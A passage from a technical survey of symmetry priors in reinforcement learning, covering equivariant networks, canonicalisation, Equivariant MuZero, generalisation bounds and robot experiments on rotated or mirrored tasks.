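The main network can be of any kind, even one already trained, but h has to be equivariant. If the input rotates by 90 degrees, the rotation that h outputs must also change by 90 degrees. Mondal uses a small group-convolutional network for h and trains it together with the main network. If the main network is convolutional, it already handles shifts, so h only has to handle rotation.

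In a test on images of rotated handwritten digits, the ordinary network misclassified 4.90%, a group-convolutional network for C4 misclassified 2.28%, and a network with canonicalisation for C4 misclassified 2.41%. Using 64 rotations instead of four reduced the canonicalisation error to 1.99%, while the running time stayed roughly constant. Mondal also added canonicalisation for quarter-turns to Segment Anything, a large pretrained network that outlines objects in pictures. This required 0.3% more parameters and 7.3% more running time.

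Some inputs have no natural standard orientation. On the empty board with four goals and the agent in the middle, every orientation looks the same, so h's choice of orientation is arbitrary, and the answer could be any of the four moves depending on that choice. Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023) say in *Equivariant MuZero* that a standard orientation may not exist even for the simple mazes in their experiments.

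### Averaging over all orientations

It is also possible to avoid choosing an orientation by running the network on all of them. If π₀ is an ordinary policy network, then

π(a | s) = (1/|G|) Σ π₀(ga | gs)

is an equivariant policy, where the sum runs over the group. The network sees every transformed version of the state and gives probabilities for the moves in each. Before averaging, the agent matches each move in the original with its transformed counterpart. This requires one run of the network per transformation, so it is cheap for a mirror symmetry and expensive for a large group.

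Two exactly equivariant agents can learn at different speeds. In the video game Pong, van der Pol and colleagues compared a network with symmetric weights with an ordinary network whose policy they averaged over the screen and its mirror image. The network with symmetric weights learned faster over the 15 million frames of the test, which covered only the early part of a typical training run. The researchers attribute this to more effective weight sharing.

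### Equivariant MuZero, worked through

Deac and colleagues applied averaging to the whole of MuZero, an agent that learns a world model and plans with it. An encoder turns the observation into an internal description, or *latent*. A transition network predicts the next latent, and three other networks predict the reward, the value and the probability of each action. The agent uses these predictions to explore possible futures before it acts.

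To build in C4, Deac and colleagues replace the single latent with four. Let X be the map, R a clockwise quarter-turn and h an ordinary convolutional network. Leaving out the action for a moment, the encoder computes

z = (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄) = (h(X), h(RX), h(R²X), h(R³X)).

If the agent sees the turned map RX, the first latent is h(RX), the second is h(R²X), and the last is h(R⁴X), which is h(X) because four quarter-turns make a full turn. The encoder therefore produces (z₂, z₃, z₄, z₁), the same latents in a different order. The full encoder also takes an action and adds a description of it to each latent, turned by the same amount as the map.

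The transition network has to preserve this shuffling. The simplest way is to apply one network τ to each latent separately, which gives (τ(z₁), τ(z₂), τ(z₃), τ(z₄)). A more flexible version gives τ all four latents each time, but starts from a different one:

(τ(z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄), τ(z₂, z₃, z₄, z₁), τ(z₃, z₄, z₁, z₂), τ(z₄, z₁, z₂, z₃)).

Deac and colleagues used the simple version for the game MiniPacman and the flexible one for Chaser, where they had more training data.

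The policy is an average over the latents:

P(a | z) = ¼ [π(a | z₁) + π(Ra | z₂) + π(R²a | z₃) + π(R³a | z₄)].

Suppose the agent is at the start of the small maze and the network π, which has no built-in symmetry, gives the following probabilities. The bold numbers are for the moves that correspond to "up" in the original map.

| Latent | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ (original map) | **0.5** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
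| z₂ (turned 90°) | 0.2 | **0.4** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| z₃ (turned 180°) | 0.4 | 0.2 | **0.3** | 0.1 |
| z₄ (turned 270°) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.6** |

The probability of going up is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.175 for right, 0.2 for down and 0.175 for left, so the agent is most likely to go up.

Now turn the maze clockwise. The latents are (z₂, z₃, z₄, z₁), and the probability of going right is

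¼ [π(right | z₂) + π(down | z₃) + π(left | z₄) + π(up | z₁)] = (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.45.

The other probabilities are 0.175 for down, 0.2 for left and 0.175 for up. The four values are the same as before, but each is now assigned to the rotated move, so the agent is most likely to go right.

On the map turned by 180 degrees, π alone would have moved up into the edge of the board. Averaging corrected this because π favoured the correct move in the other three views. If π had been wrong in most views, the agent could have been wrong in all four mazes. Equivariance makes an agent consistent across the copies, but the agent still has to learn the correct behaviour.

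The reward and the value should not change when the map turns, so Deac and colleagues add up the latents before predicting them:

R(z) = ρ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) and V(z) = v(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄),

where ρ and v are ordinary networks. If the latents were the pairs (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 0), their sum would be (4, 4) in any order.

Summing over rotations too early can discard information the agent needs, such as the direction of an action relative to the state. Wang and colleagues noticed this risk in a network that scores a robot's action in a given state. If the last step is a plain weighted sum that respects the rotations, it has to sum the state's parts and the action's parts separately. The score then stays the same when the action turns and the state does not, so moving towards an object would score the same as moving away from it. Wang and colleagues avoid this by taking a maximum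 over the rotations instead of a sum. Equivariant MuZero passes each view of the map through the non-linear transition network together with the matching view of the action, and only then sums, so the reward can still depend on how the two are aligned.

### Does planning preserve the symmetry?

MuZero does not simply take the action its policy network prefers. It runs a *tree search*, which simulates many sequences of moves and keeps two numbers for each action a in each imagined state s: how often it has tried the action, N(s, a), and the average return that followed, Q(s, a). At each step of a simulation it picks the action with the highest

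Q(s, a) + P(a | s) · c(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where c(s) depends only on how often the search has visited s. The second term favours actions that the policy network likes and the search has rarely tried.

Deac and colleagues prove that the search is equivariant if the encoder, transition and policy networks are equivariant and the reward and value networks are invariant. The proof compares a search from the original map with one from the turned map. Before the first simulation, all counts and averages are zero in both. Suppose that after some number of simulations the two searches match, except that every move is turned. In the next simulation, each action has the same score as its turned counterpart, so both searches pick corresponding moves and reach corresponding imagined states. The predicted rewards and values are equal, so both searches update their counts and averages by the same amounts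 and still match. By induction, they match after the last simulation, so their final choices also correspond.

Always resolving ties between moves in favour of "up" would break the symmetry, so Deac and colleagues choose among tied moves at random. Corresponding moves then have equal probabilities, although two individual runs may differ.

### What the designer has to know

All these constructions require the designer to know the group and how each transformation changes the observations and the actions. Equivariant MuZero uses this knowledge only in its encoder and policy, since the other networks work with four latents in a cycle. The table shows what designers specified for four environments. The first three come from van der Pol and colleagues, and the fourth, the robot arm, comes from Wang and colleagues.

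| Environment | Transformation | Change to the observation | Change to the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Mirror image | All four numbers change sign | Left and right swap |
| Grid with a predator and its prey | Quarter-turns | The image turns | The four moves turn; "stay" does not change |
| Pong | Top-to-bottom flip | The screen flips | Up and down swap |
| Robot arm | Rotation on the table top | The image turns; the depth recorded at each point does not change | Horizontal movement turns; the other commands do not change |

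This can take careful thought when an action has several parts. The robot arm's action specifies how far to move the gripper horizontally and vertically, how much to rotate it, and how wide to open it. Only the horizontal movement turns with the scene. A clockwise rotation of the gripper remains clockwise when the scene turns but would become anticlockwise in a mirror image, so a designer who added reflections to the group would have to change the rule for the rotation command.

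The agent's view of the scene also matters. Wang and colleagues centre the image on the gripper but keep its orientation fixed relative to the robot's base. They warn that their assumptions do not hold exactly if the camera views the scene from the side or the robot's arm is visible.

Finding symmetries by computer is hard in general. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran proved in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (2008) that it is exactly as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and links are the same apart from their labels. No known method is guaranteed to work efficiently for every such pair, although existing programs do well on average. The result also assumes a complete description of the decision process, which a learning agent does not have. Most designers therefore supply the symmetry themselves, though some newer methods learn part of it from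 data.

### When the policy is invariant by mistake

A designer can choose the correct symmetry group and still apply it wrongly, most easily by making the policy invariant when it should be equivariant.

At the start of the small maze, an invariant policy has some probability of going up, right, down or left, and these four probabilities are the same in all the turned copies. The correct first move is up in the original maze, and right, down and left in the others. Averaged over the four mazes, the chance of a correct first move is

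(p(up) + p(right) + p(down) + p(left)) / 4 = 1/4,

because the probabilities add up to 1. No amount of training can change this.

The same mistake is easy to make in code. Suppose a programmer averages the policy over the four views but forgets to match each move with its turned counterpart. A perfect network outputs "up", "right", "down" and "left" in the four views, so the average gives each move a probability of 0.25. This happens in every cell of the maze, because each has a single best move. The agent therefore moves at random and earns a return of about 0.12 instead of 0.729.

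Some methods introduce invariance earlier, by training an encoder to give the same description to altered versions of an image. Wang and colleagues point out that these methods can learn only invariant features. This is harmless if the alteration is a change of colour, because the correct action stays the same. But an encoder that is invariant to rotation discards the direction the map is facing, and no later layer can recover it. Van der Pol and colleagues similarly observe that data augmentation, in most of the work they review, alters the image but leaves the action values unchanged. To teach an agent about rotation, the training data would have to rotate the actions too.

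## Which unseen tasks does a symmetry prior solve by construction?

An equivariant agent that solves a maze also solves every rotated copy of it, including copies it has never seen. Provided that the environment has the symmetry, any equivariant policy, good or bad, provably performs the same on the rotated copies as on the original.

### Matching the trajectories

A *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. If the original task starts at s₀, the copy starts at gs₀. Transforming every state and action in τ gives gτ, which is a trajectory in the copy. *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2026) relies on two facts about such pairs.

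The first is that τ and gτ have the same return, because R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) at every step. The second is that they are equally likely. The probability of τ is

π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₀, a₀, s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₁, a₁, s₂) · …

An equivariant policy has π(ga | gs) = π(a | s), and a group-invariant environment has T(gs, ga, gs′) = T(s, a, s′). Each policy and transition factor in the probability of the transformed trajectory gτ therefore equals the corresponding factor for τ.

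Because g is reversible, every trajectory in the copy is the partner of exactly one trajectory in the original. The expected return is the sum of probability times return over all trajectories. This sum has the same terms for the copy and the original, so their expected returns are equal.

Suppose a half-trained agent picks the correct move with probability 0.9 in each cell along the route through the small maze. It goes up, up, right, right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and earns a return of 0.729 when it does. In the quarter-turned maze it goes right, right, down, down with the same probability and return. Its mistakes turn with the maze too, so a wasted push to the left at the original start corresponds to a wasted push upwards at the turned start.

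The whole agent has to respect the symmetry, including any planner, as the tree search in Equivariant MuZero does. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves a similar result for whole episodes, but warns that a planner can break the symmetry even if the world model is exact. For example, a planner that limits sideways and forward movement separately allows any move within a square. The only rotations that leave a square unchanged are quarter-turns, so the exact guarantee holds only for those.

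### Equal return is not high return

If an equivariant policy tries to move down at the start of the small maze, it tries to move left at the start of the copy rotated by a quarter turn. The edge of the board blocks both moves, so the agent stays in place and gets no reward in any of the four copies.

Wang points out that a model whose error is the same at every orientation does as well at new orientations as at familiar ones, but may do poorly at all of them. In one of Wang's three-dimensional tests, the world model's error was the same at every orientation but still about 43% of the error from predicting that nothing would change.

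The gap between a task and its copies is zero even before training, when the network's weights are random. Wang therefore treats the measurement mainly as a check on the code, because a larger gap would indicate a mistake in implementing the symmetry.

The equality also connects the two parts of the claim made for the Symmetry-Invariant Transformer, because an exact symmetry prior that reduced an agent's return on the training task would reduce its return on every transformed copy by the same amount.

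### How many tasks does the guarantee cover?

Under C4, five training mazes cover at most 5 × 4 = 20 mazes, 15 of them new. The total is lower if two training mazes are rotated copies of each other, or if a maze looks the same after a rotation of 90° or 180° and so has a smaller orbit.

Suppose three of the five mazes have no rotational symmetry, so each has an orbit of four members. The fourth has the agent in the middle and goals in two opposite corners. It looks the same after a half-turn, so its orbit has 4 / 2 = 2 members. The fifth is the empty board with a goal in every corner. It looks the same after every quarter-turn, so its orbit has one member. Together, the five orbits cover 12 + 2 + 1 = 15 mazes, 10 of them new.

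Adding reflections raises the maximum from 20 to 40. The small maze has eight different versions under D4. If we remove the wall in its bottom row, the maze becomes its own mirror image across the diagonal from S to G, so it has only 8 / 2 = 4 different versions.

These numbers are small compared with the number of possible mazes. A three-by-three board with one start, one goal and any pattern of walls in the other seven cells has 9 × 8 × 2⁷ = 9,216 layouts, although some have no solution. A quarter-turn or half-turn always changes the layout, because only the middle cell stays in place and it cannot hold both the start and the goal. The layouts therefore form 2,304 orbits of four under C4. Five training mazes cover at most five orbits, or about 0.2% of the layouts.

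A larger symmetry group gives more copies of each task but no new layouts. If a robot's workspace looks the same from every angle, each training scene has infinitely many rotated copies, but none of them changes how the objects are arranged relative to one another.

Symmetry does not guarantee that an agent will solve a maze outside the training orbits. If an equivariant policy solves all five training mazes, we can change its moves in one such maze and make the corresponding changes in that maze's symmetric copies. The altered policy is still equivariant and still solves the training mazes, so neither the symmetry nor the training return determines how the agent behaves in the new maze. The symmetry only ensures that the agent performs the same in all four versions of that maze.

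The coverage count also assumes the designer built in the whole group. An agent that has to learn the symmetry from some of the group's transformations needs a different analysis, such as the bound that Weltevrede and colleagues derive.

### Fewer policies to choose between

A symmetry prior might still help indirectly in a maze outside the orbits, because it leaves fewer policies that fit the training data. The small maze and its three copies have 24 states in which the agent must choose one of four moves. That allows 4²⁴ deterministic policies (about 280 trillion), of which only 4⁶ = 4,096 are equivariant. Once training has fixed the move in each of the original maze's six cells, an equivariant policy's moves in the copies are fixed too, while an unconstrained policy could still choose them in 4¹⁸ ways (about 69 billion).

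A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so theorists measure the size of a policy class by its *covering number*, the smallest number of policies needed so that every policy in the class lies within a distance r of one of them. *PRISM* (2026), which introduces a method for training robots on several rewards at once, proves for a mirror symmetry that the equivariant policies in a class have a covering number no larger than that of the full class. Averaging a policy with its mirrored version makes it equivariant, leaves it unchanged if it was already equivariant, and never moves two policies further apart. Averaging every policy in a cover of the full class therefore gives a cover of the equivariant policies that contains no more policies than the original.

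The paper then bounds the difference between a policy's average return over N training episodes and its expected return over new ones. The bound grows roughly with the square root of log(covering number) / N, so it is no larger for equivariant policies. The two bounds may be equal, and a smaller upper bound does not prove that the actual gap is smaller. The result requires the training and test episodes to be independent draws from the same source. In *PRISM*, a penalty encourages symmetry without enforcing it, so the agents are only approximately symmetric and their bound has an extra term for the remaining asymmetry.

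### How much faster can an agent learn?

A symmetric agent can also apply what it learns in one state to every equivalent state. To estimate how much experience this saves, Mazouz and colleagues start from a standard bound on the number of episodes in which an agent's policy falls more than ε short of the best expected return. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring logarithmic factors, this number is at most proportional to

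H² · C · |S| · |A| · ln(1/δ) / ε².

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and C is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. The researchers assume that the agent knows the rewards but has to learn the effects of its actions.

Their main theorem divides this bound by the product of three orbit sizes, one each for states, actions and the states an action can lead to. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the number of episodes any algorithm needs, and divides it by the orbit sizes for states and actions. For continuous spaces, the researchers replace the numbers of states and actions with covering numbers.

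The small maze shows that multiplying the state and action reductions can overstate the saving. The maze and its three copies have 24 states, in orbits of four, and four moves, in a single orbit. Dividing both numbers by four leaves six merged states and one merged action. But an agent with only one action has no choice, so every policy would be optimal. The correct merged process has 24 state–action pairs, a quarter of the original 96.

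The error comes from merging states and actions separately. A rotation moves both at once, so the orbit of a pair (s, a) is the set of pairs (gs, ga), which has at most |G| members. Merging can therefore reduce the number of distinct pairs by at most a factor of |G|, and by less if some states are themselves symmetric. A designer can merge actions separately only if they are interchangeable in the same state, like the duplicate actions in Procgen. The third factor can add a further reduction only when one action can lead to several versions of the same state, which never happens in the maze.

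Mazouz and colleagues define a symmetry as a transformation that acts on states and actions together. Cioba and colleagues note that merging states and actions separately does not, in general, produce a simpler decision process, and they count orbits of state-action pairs instead.

Mazouz and colleagues' result for a ring of cells avoids the problem because rotating the ring changes the state but not the actions. The bound therefore falls by a factor of |G|, the number of rotations. In the paper's example, the ring has 100,000 states and as many rotations, so the bound falls by a factor of 100,000. This is an extreme case, because all the states merge into one.

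### Rings, cubes and robots

In the ring experiment, each cell other than the goal has a 70% chance of containing a mine. The agent moves one or two cells in either direction, and each episode uses a new ring. Mazouz and colleagues trained the same ordinary network both on unrotated rings and on rings rotated so that the goal was always in cell zero. This rotation is a form of canonicalisation, which builds the symmetry into the input rather than the network.

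The table gives the average number of steps to convergence over ten runs. The ring bound predicts a saving equal to the number of cells.

| Cells | Ordinary | Symmetric | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 | none |
| 10 | 485 | 405 | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 times |
| 30 | 3,016 | 997 | 3.0 times |
| 35 | 6,207 | 1,351 | 4.6 times |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 times |

The saving grows with the ring, as expected from the theory, but its size does not match the prediction. For rings of up to 35 cells, the saving is far below the number of cells, and at 40 cells it is about twice that number. The group's size is therefore a poor predictor of the saving in practice, though this does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case and a different learning algorithm. In a three-dimensional version of the game, the symmetric agent's final reward averaged 17.0,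 compared with −67.4 for the ordinary agent.

The Rubik's cube experiment used the 24 rotations of the whole cube. One agent canonicalised each scrambled cube, replacing it with a standard member of its orbit, and another had an equivariant network. All the agents solved every two-by-two cube. On five-by-five cubes, the ordinary agent, which had no built-in symmetry, solved 42.7%, the canonicalising agent 83.7% and the equivariant network 81.0%. The similar scores of the two symmetric agents suggest that the symmetry matters more than how the designer imposes it.

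The researchers tested the agents on fresh scrambles. A large cube has so many arrangements that a long scramble is very unlikely to be a rotated copy of one from training, so most of the gain there must be indirect. But all scrambles of one cube share the same moves and goal, so they are different starting points in one environment. The symmetric agents also earned higher returns than ordinary ones in two simulated robot tasks, stacking blocks and assembling nuts.

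### Regret with known symmetries

Cioba and colleagues measure learning speed by *cumulative regret*, the agent's total shortfall from the best possible return over all training episodes. Their first result concerns an agent that stores a separate value for every state–action pair. When the agent tries one pair, it updates the values of all pairs in the same orbit, so a single move in the small maze changes four values.

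With high probability, the regret after T steps is at most proportional to √(H⁴nT), again ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of orbits of pairs. C4 can divide n by four, which halves the bound. The bound on average regret per step is proportional to √(n/T), so the agent then needs only a quarter as many steps to guarantee a given average. This matches the factor of |G| saved in the ring bound.

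Their second method estimates the value of a new pair from its similarity to pairs the agent has already tried, and averages that similarity over the group. Its regret bound falls by a factor of |G| instead of √|G|, assuming the complexity of the similarity measure shrinks in a particular way as the group grows. This larger reduction doesn't make the method better, because when there are finitely many pairs, its original bound is proportional to the number of pairs rather than the square root of that number, so removing pairs lowers it more.

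Cioba and colleagues tested this method on a version of Frozen Lake, a game where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. In one experiment, each episode used one of the eight rotated and mirrored versions of the same layout, so the agent could meet all eight during training. The symmetric method accumulated less regret than the standard one.

In another experiment, every episode had a new random layout. After each of 2,000 training episodes, the researchers tested the agent on 40 random layouts. Over 20 runs, the symmetric method had the higher average return throughout training, although both methods were still improving at the end. This is direct evidence of better performance on new layouts, but some of them may have been rotated or mirrored copies of training layouts, in which case part of the gain came from the symmetry guarantee. In its basic form, the method is too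 slow for problems that need more than a few thousand samples.

### Why fast learning does not guarantee transfer

A bound on learning speed compares the agent with the best policy in the environment where it is learning. An agent can quickly match that policy in one maze by memorising the route, so the bound does not measure how well the agent would do in a different maze.

One way around this is to treat the level generator as a single environment. The map becomes part of the state, and each episode begins with a new map, as in the ring experiment. Learning quickly in this environment does mean performing well on new levels, but the states now include every possible map. Even after merging rotations and reflections, the 2²²⁵ layouts of a 15 by 15 grid form at least 2²²² orbits, so a bound that depends on the number of states is useless with or without the symmetry.

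Generalisation can also be hard when the environments are similar. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) constructs a family of environments in which actions have the same effects and rewards differ only slightly. One policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them, and a known algorithm solves each one efficiently. Yet the number of queries needed to find a policy with a good average return across the family can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. With two actions and 30 steps, there are about a billion possible action sequences.

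Malik and colleagues show that a stronger condition is enough when actions have the same, non-random effects in every environment. The condition is that a single policy is close to optimal from every state in every environment, not only from the start. Equivariance does not ensure this, because it relates each task only to its own symmetric copies.

A more common assumption is that the training and test tasks are independent draws from the same distribution. For this setting, *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen et al., 2022) gives an algorithm that finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best that any single policy can achieve. The number of training tasks it needs is proportional to log N / ε², where N is the covering number of the policies it can choose from. Performing well on *each* new task can be impossible because, as in Biedenkapp's example,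 tasks that look identical may require different actions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate transfer from learning within each environment. Their agent learns from stored data on n environments. With high probability, its average shortfall on new ones is at most

7√(2 log(6N/δ) / n) + (learning error within the training environments).

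Results on learning speed concern the second term. The first term shrinks only if the agent trains on more environments or chooses from a smaller class of policies. Symmetry can help by making that class smaller.

A policy that can act independently on each of the 9,216 three-by-three boards has at least four options per board, so N is at least 4⁹²¹⁶. The first term then stays above 1, the largest possible return, until n exceeds about 1.2 million. Equivariance under C4 reduces the independent choices at the start from 9,216 to 2,304, which lowers this threshold to about 310,000. That is the same improvement as training on four times as many boards, but 310,000 is still far more than the number of different layouts. A useful guarantee needs a much stronger restriction than symmetry, such as a class of policies that apply one simple rule to every maze.

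Such guarantees are possible in some settings. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) derives upper bounds on a robot's expected cost in new environments, and reports strong bounds for obstacle avoidance from relatively few training environments. The result of Wang, Yang and colleagues, by contrast, does not apply if the task generator changes between training and testing.

Another assumption is that rewards and the effects of actions change smoothly with the context. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* uses this assumption to estimate what would happen in contexts close to a training one, and trains the agent on those estimates. The assumption suits a quantity such as the mass of a robot's arm, where a small change has a small effect. It suits mazes less well, because one extra wall can close the only route to the goal.

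## Does built-in symmetry help when the unseen task is a rotated or mirrored copy?

An equivariant agent in a symmetric environment earns the same return on a rotated or mirrored copy of a task as on the original. Experiments rarely meet these conditions exactly. For example, a robot arm's base stays in place when the scene turns, and many networks are equivariant to only a few of the possible rotations. Still, equivariant agents have done better on the copies than ordinary agents trained only on the original, often by a wide margin.

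### Objects and goals in new directions

Wang and colleagues tested this on two tasks with a simulated robot arm, pulling a block until it touched another block and opening a drawer. During training, the two blocks always had the same relative orientation and the drawer always faced the same way. At test time, the orientations were random.

The agents learned by reinforcement, helped by examples that a hand-written planner supplied before training began. The training objective rewarded agreement with these examples. In their other experiments the researchers added rotated copies of the agent's experience to its memory, but they switched this off here so that no agent could learn about other orientations from its data. Over four runs, only the equivariant agent coped with random orientations. The paper plots the scores but gives no success rates in the text.

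The equivariant network's symmetry guarantee covered only the eight rotations that are multiples of 45°. A randomly turned drawer can be up to 22.5° from the nearest of these, so the network had to interpolate between them. When Wang and colleagues kept the orientation fixed in both training and testing, the equivariant agent's lead was smaller.

*Subequivariant Graph Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments* (2023) reports a similar test with simulated bodies that learn to move towards a destination. The bodies always started at the same angle in training. At other starting angles, the equivariant agent, SET, still did well, but the performance of the ordinary agent, SWAT, dropped rapidly and was lowest when the body started facing backwards.

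Transfer was less complete in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where a simulated arm pushed or carried objects to a goal. The training goals all lay in one quadrant of the workspace, while the test goals could lie anywhere in the workspace. Quarter-turns of that quadrant cover the whole workspace, so every test goal was a rotated version of a possible training goal. Over three runs, the equivariant agent did better than the ordinary one and its results varied less. But both did worse than agents trained on goals from the whole workspace, whereas with perfect symmetry the equivariant agent should have lost little or nothing. The experiment does not show why, but one possibility is that the arm's base does not turn with the goals.

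### Doors that open the other way

In *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to stand on its hind legs, push a door open and walk through. Some doors open to the left and others to the right, as mirror images. Three agents learned the task with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm: one with an ordinary network, one with an ordinary network and mirrored training data, and one with mirror symmetry built into its network.

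The table shows the average success rate over three runs, in per cent, and the spread between runs. The tests included both kinds of door. In the last column, the robot started with its body tilted or turned by up to 15°, further than in training.

| Agent | Doors in training | Usual starts | Best run | Tilted starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One side | 43.4 ± 1.7 | 44.5 | 27.5 ± 2.3 |
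| Augmented | One side | 54.4 ± 32.6 | 87.0 | 38.2 ± 19.2 |
| Equivariant | One side | 65.7 ± 23.2 | 88.0 | 44.2 ± 9.4 |
| Ordinary | Both sides | 61.2 ± 7.6 | 69.6 | 43.0 ± 2.2 |
| Augmented | Both sides | 50.2 ± 36.5 | 75.0 | 36.5 ± 26.0 |
| Equivariant | Both sides | 59.9 ± 17.4 | 74.7 | 38.6 ± 15.5 |

Su and colleagues also report how unevenly each agent's successes divide between familiar and mirrored doors. If the tests included equal numbers of each, the ordinary agent with one-sided training opened about 87% of the familiar doors and almost none of the mirrored ones, while the equivariant agent opened about 66% of each on average. The equivariant agent's best run reached 88%, so it could learn the task as well as the ordinary agent, but did so less reliably.

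When both agents trained on both kinds of door, the equivariant agent's advantage disappeared. The ordinary agent did slightly better from both the usual and the tilted starts, but the equivariant agent's results varied too much for either difference to mean much. The paper reports that the equivariant policy beats the ordinary one by 4.47 percentage points, but this compares an equivariant agent trained on one kind of door with an ordinary agent trained on both. The comparison does show that training on one kind can be enough for an equivariant agent.

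The equivariant agent unexpectedly did better after training on one side than on both. Su and colleagues suggest this is because they randomly varied the friction and motor settings of the robot's joints during training, which made individual simulated robots lopsided. A lopsided robot's experience with left doors does not exactly mirror its experience with right doors, so training on both conflicts with the built-in symmetry. Training on one kind of door cannot cause this conflict. With three runs and such a large spread, the difference could also be due to chance.

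A robot in a perfectly symmetric pose has a problem similar to that of the empty board with four goals. The pose is its own mirror image, so a deterministic equivariant policy must move both sides of the body identically and cannot lift one foot before the other. Su and colleagues solved this by giving the agent a clock signal for the walking rhythm. The mirror transformation also shifts this signal, so the robot's state is no longer its own mirror image.

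On a real robot, the equivariant policy opened both left-handed and right-handed doors after training only on right-handed ones, whereas the ordinary policy fell over. In another task, turning while standing on two legs, the augmented policy was the most robust and succeeded in nine of ten trials. Su and colleagues attribute this to small asymmetries in the real robot's body and motors, which a policy can adapt to if it isn't strictly constrained to be symmetric.

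### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Several other studies use imitation learning, in which the network learns to copy recorded demonstrations and receives no reward. The argument for equal returns still applies, because it depends on the finished policy and the environment, not on the training method.

Siebenborn, Ordoñez Apraez and colleagues (2026), in *Morphologically Equivariant Flow Matching for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, trained a two-armed robot in simulation to lift a box and open a cabinet. They used demonstrations of only one version of each task, then tested the robot on that version and its mirror image. They compared an ordinary network with three ways of using the symmetry: mirrored copies of the demonstrations, a penalty on asymmetric outputs, and an equivariant network. The table gives success rates on the original task, then on the mirrored one.

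| Method | Box lifting | Cabinet opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59% / 0% | 89% / 0% |
| Mirrored demonstrations | 63% / 67% | 90% / 88% |
| Penalty on asymmetry | 70% / 72% | 85% / 87% |
| Equivariant network | 67% / 66% | 87% / 83% |

The ordinary network never succeeded on a mirrored task, while the other three did about as well on mirrored tasks as on the originals. None of those three was clearly best, so using the symmetry mattered for these tasks, but the choice of method did not. The four-point difference for the equivariant network in cabinet opening is small enough to be noise.

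Siebenborn and colleagues then taught a real robot to put a can in a bowl with its left arm and tested it on the mirrored task with its right. All four methods succeeded in all ten attempts with the left arm. With the right arm, the ordinary network failed all ten attempts, while the other three methods succeeded in all ten. This task was easier than the simulated box lifting because the robot used one arm at a time and its base did not move.

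Mirror symmetry involves only one transformation, while *EquiBot* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) built in rotation, movement and change of size together. Its robots represent objects as sets of points in space. In four simulated tasks, the ordinary policy did very well in the original setting but much worse when the researchers turned, enlarged or moved the scene. A policy trained on altered demonstrations did especially well when only the rotation changed, because its training data covered those rotations. Its performance fell sharply when the objects moved a long way or when rotation, size and position all changed at once. *EquiBot*'s performance fell the least overall.

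Yang and colleagues also taught real robots from 15 short videos of people doing each task. In two tasks, packing a suitcase and folding a towel, they tested the robots with new objects and moved and turned the layout. *EquiBot* succeeded in 32 of 50 attempts, while the ordinary policy failed in all 50. This test is harder than a rotated copy, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from symmetry under rotation and how much from coping better with new objects.

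*EquiVLA* (2026) tests a network at angles between the rotations covered by its built-in symmetry. It adds symmetry under 45° turns to GR00T N1.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. With the scene in its usual orientation, the equivariant version succeeded in 98.0% of attempts and the original model in 83.4%. After a 10° turn, these rates fell to 54.4% and 25.0%. By 25°, the original model's success rate was near zero. Symmetry under 45° turns does not guarantee the same performance after a 10° turn, and here the equivariant network interpolated only partly between the angles it covers.

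### A world model with the same error at every orientation

Hongbo Wang studied both prediction and control. The agent in these experiments plans with a learned world model instead of learning a policy from rewards.

An encoder E turns an observation s into an internal description, E(s). A predictor f then takes this description and an action a, and predicts the description of the next observation, s′. Writing F(s, a) for f(E(s), a), the model's relative error over a set of examples is

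Σ ‖F(s, a) − E(s′)‖² / Σ ‖E(s′) − E(s)‖².

An error of 0 means perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting that nothing will change. Wang proves that this error is identical at every orientation under three conditions:

- Turning the observation by g turns its description by a matrix ρ(g), so E(gs) = ρ(g)E(s).
- The predictor respects the same turn, so f(ρ(g)z, ga) = ρ(g)f(z, a) for any description z.
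- Multiplying by ρ(g) does not change the length of a vector.

The first two conditions give

F(gs, ga) − E(gs′) = ρ(g)[F(s, a) − E(s′)].

The error on the turned example is therefore the old error vector, rotated. By the third condition it has the same length, so the numerator does not change. The same reasoning applies to E(gs′) − E(gs), so the denominator does not change either. If the error vector is (3, 4) and the true change has length 10, the relative error is 25/100 = 0.25. A quarter-turn changes the error vector to (−4, 3), and the relative error is still 0.25.

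Wang trained models on a limited range of orientations, usually 90° wide, and then tested them on examples rotated outside that range. The first test used PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position on a flat surface. Others used 3D point clouds. The comparison model was an ordinary network, several times larger and trained without rotated data. The table gives the error at unseen orientations divided by the error at familiar ones, as the median of five runs. For the simulated tests, the unseen figure is the worst error at any unseen orientation.

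| Test | Equivariant | Ordinary (range over runs) |
|---|---|---|
| PushT, two dimensions | 1.00 | 12.7 (9.8–15.2) |
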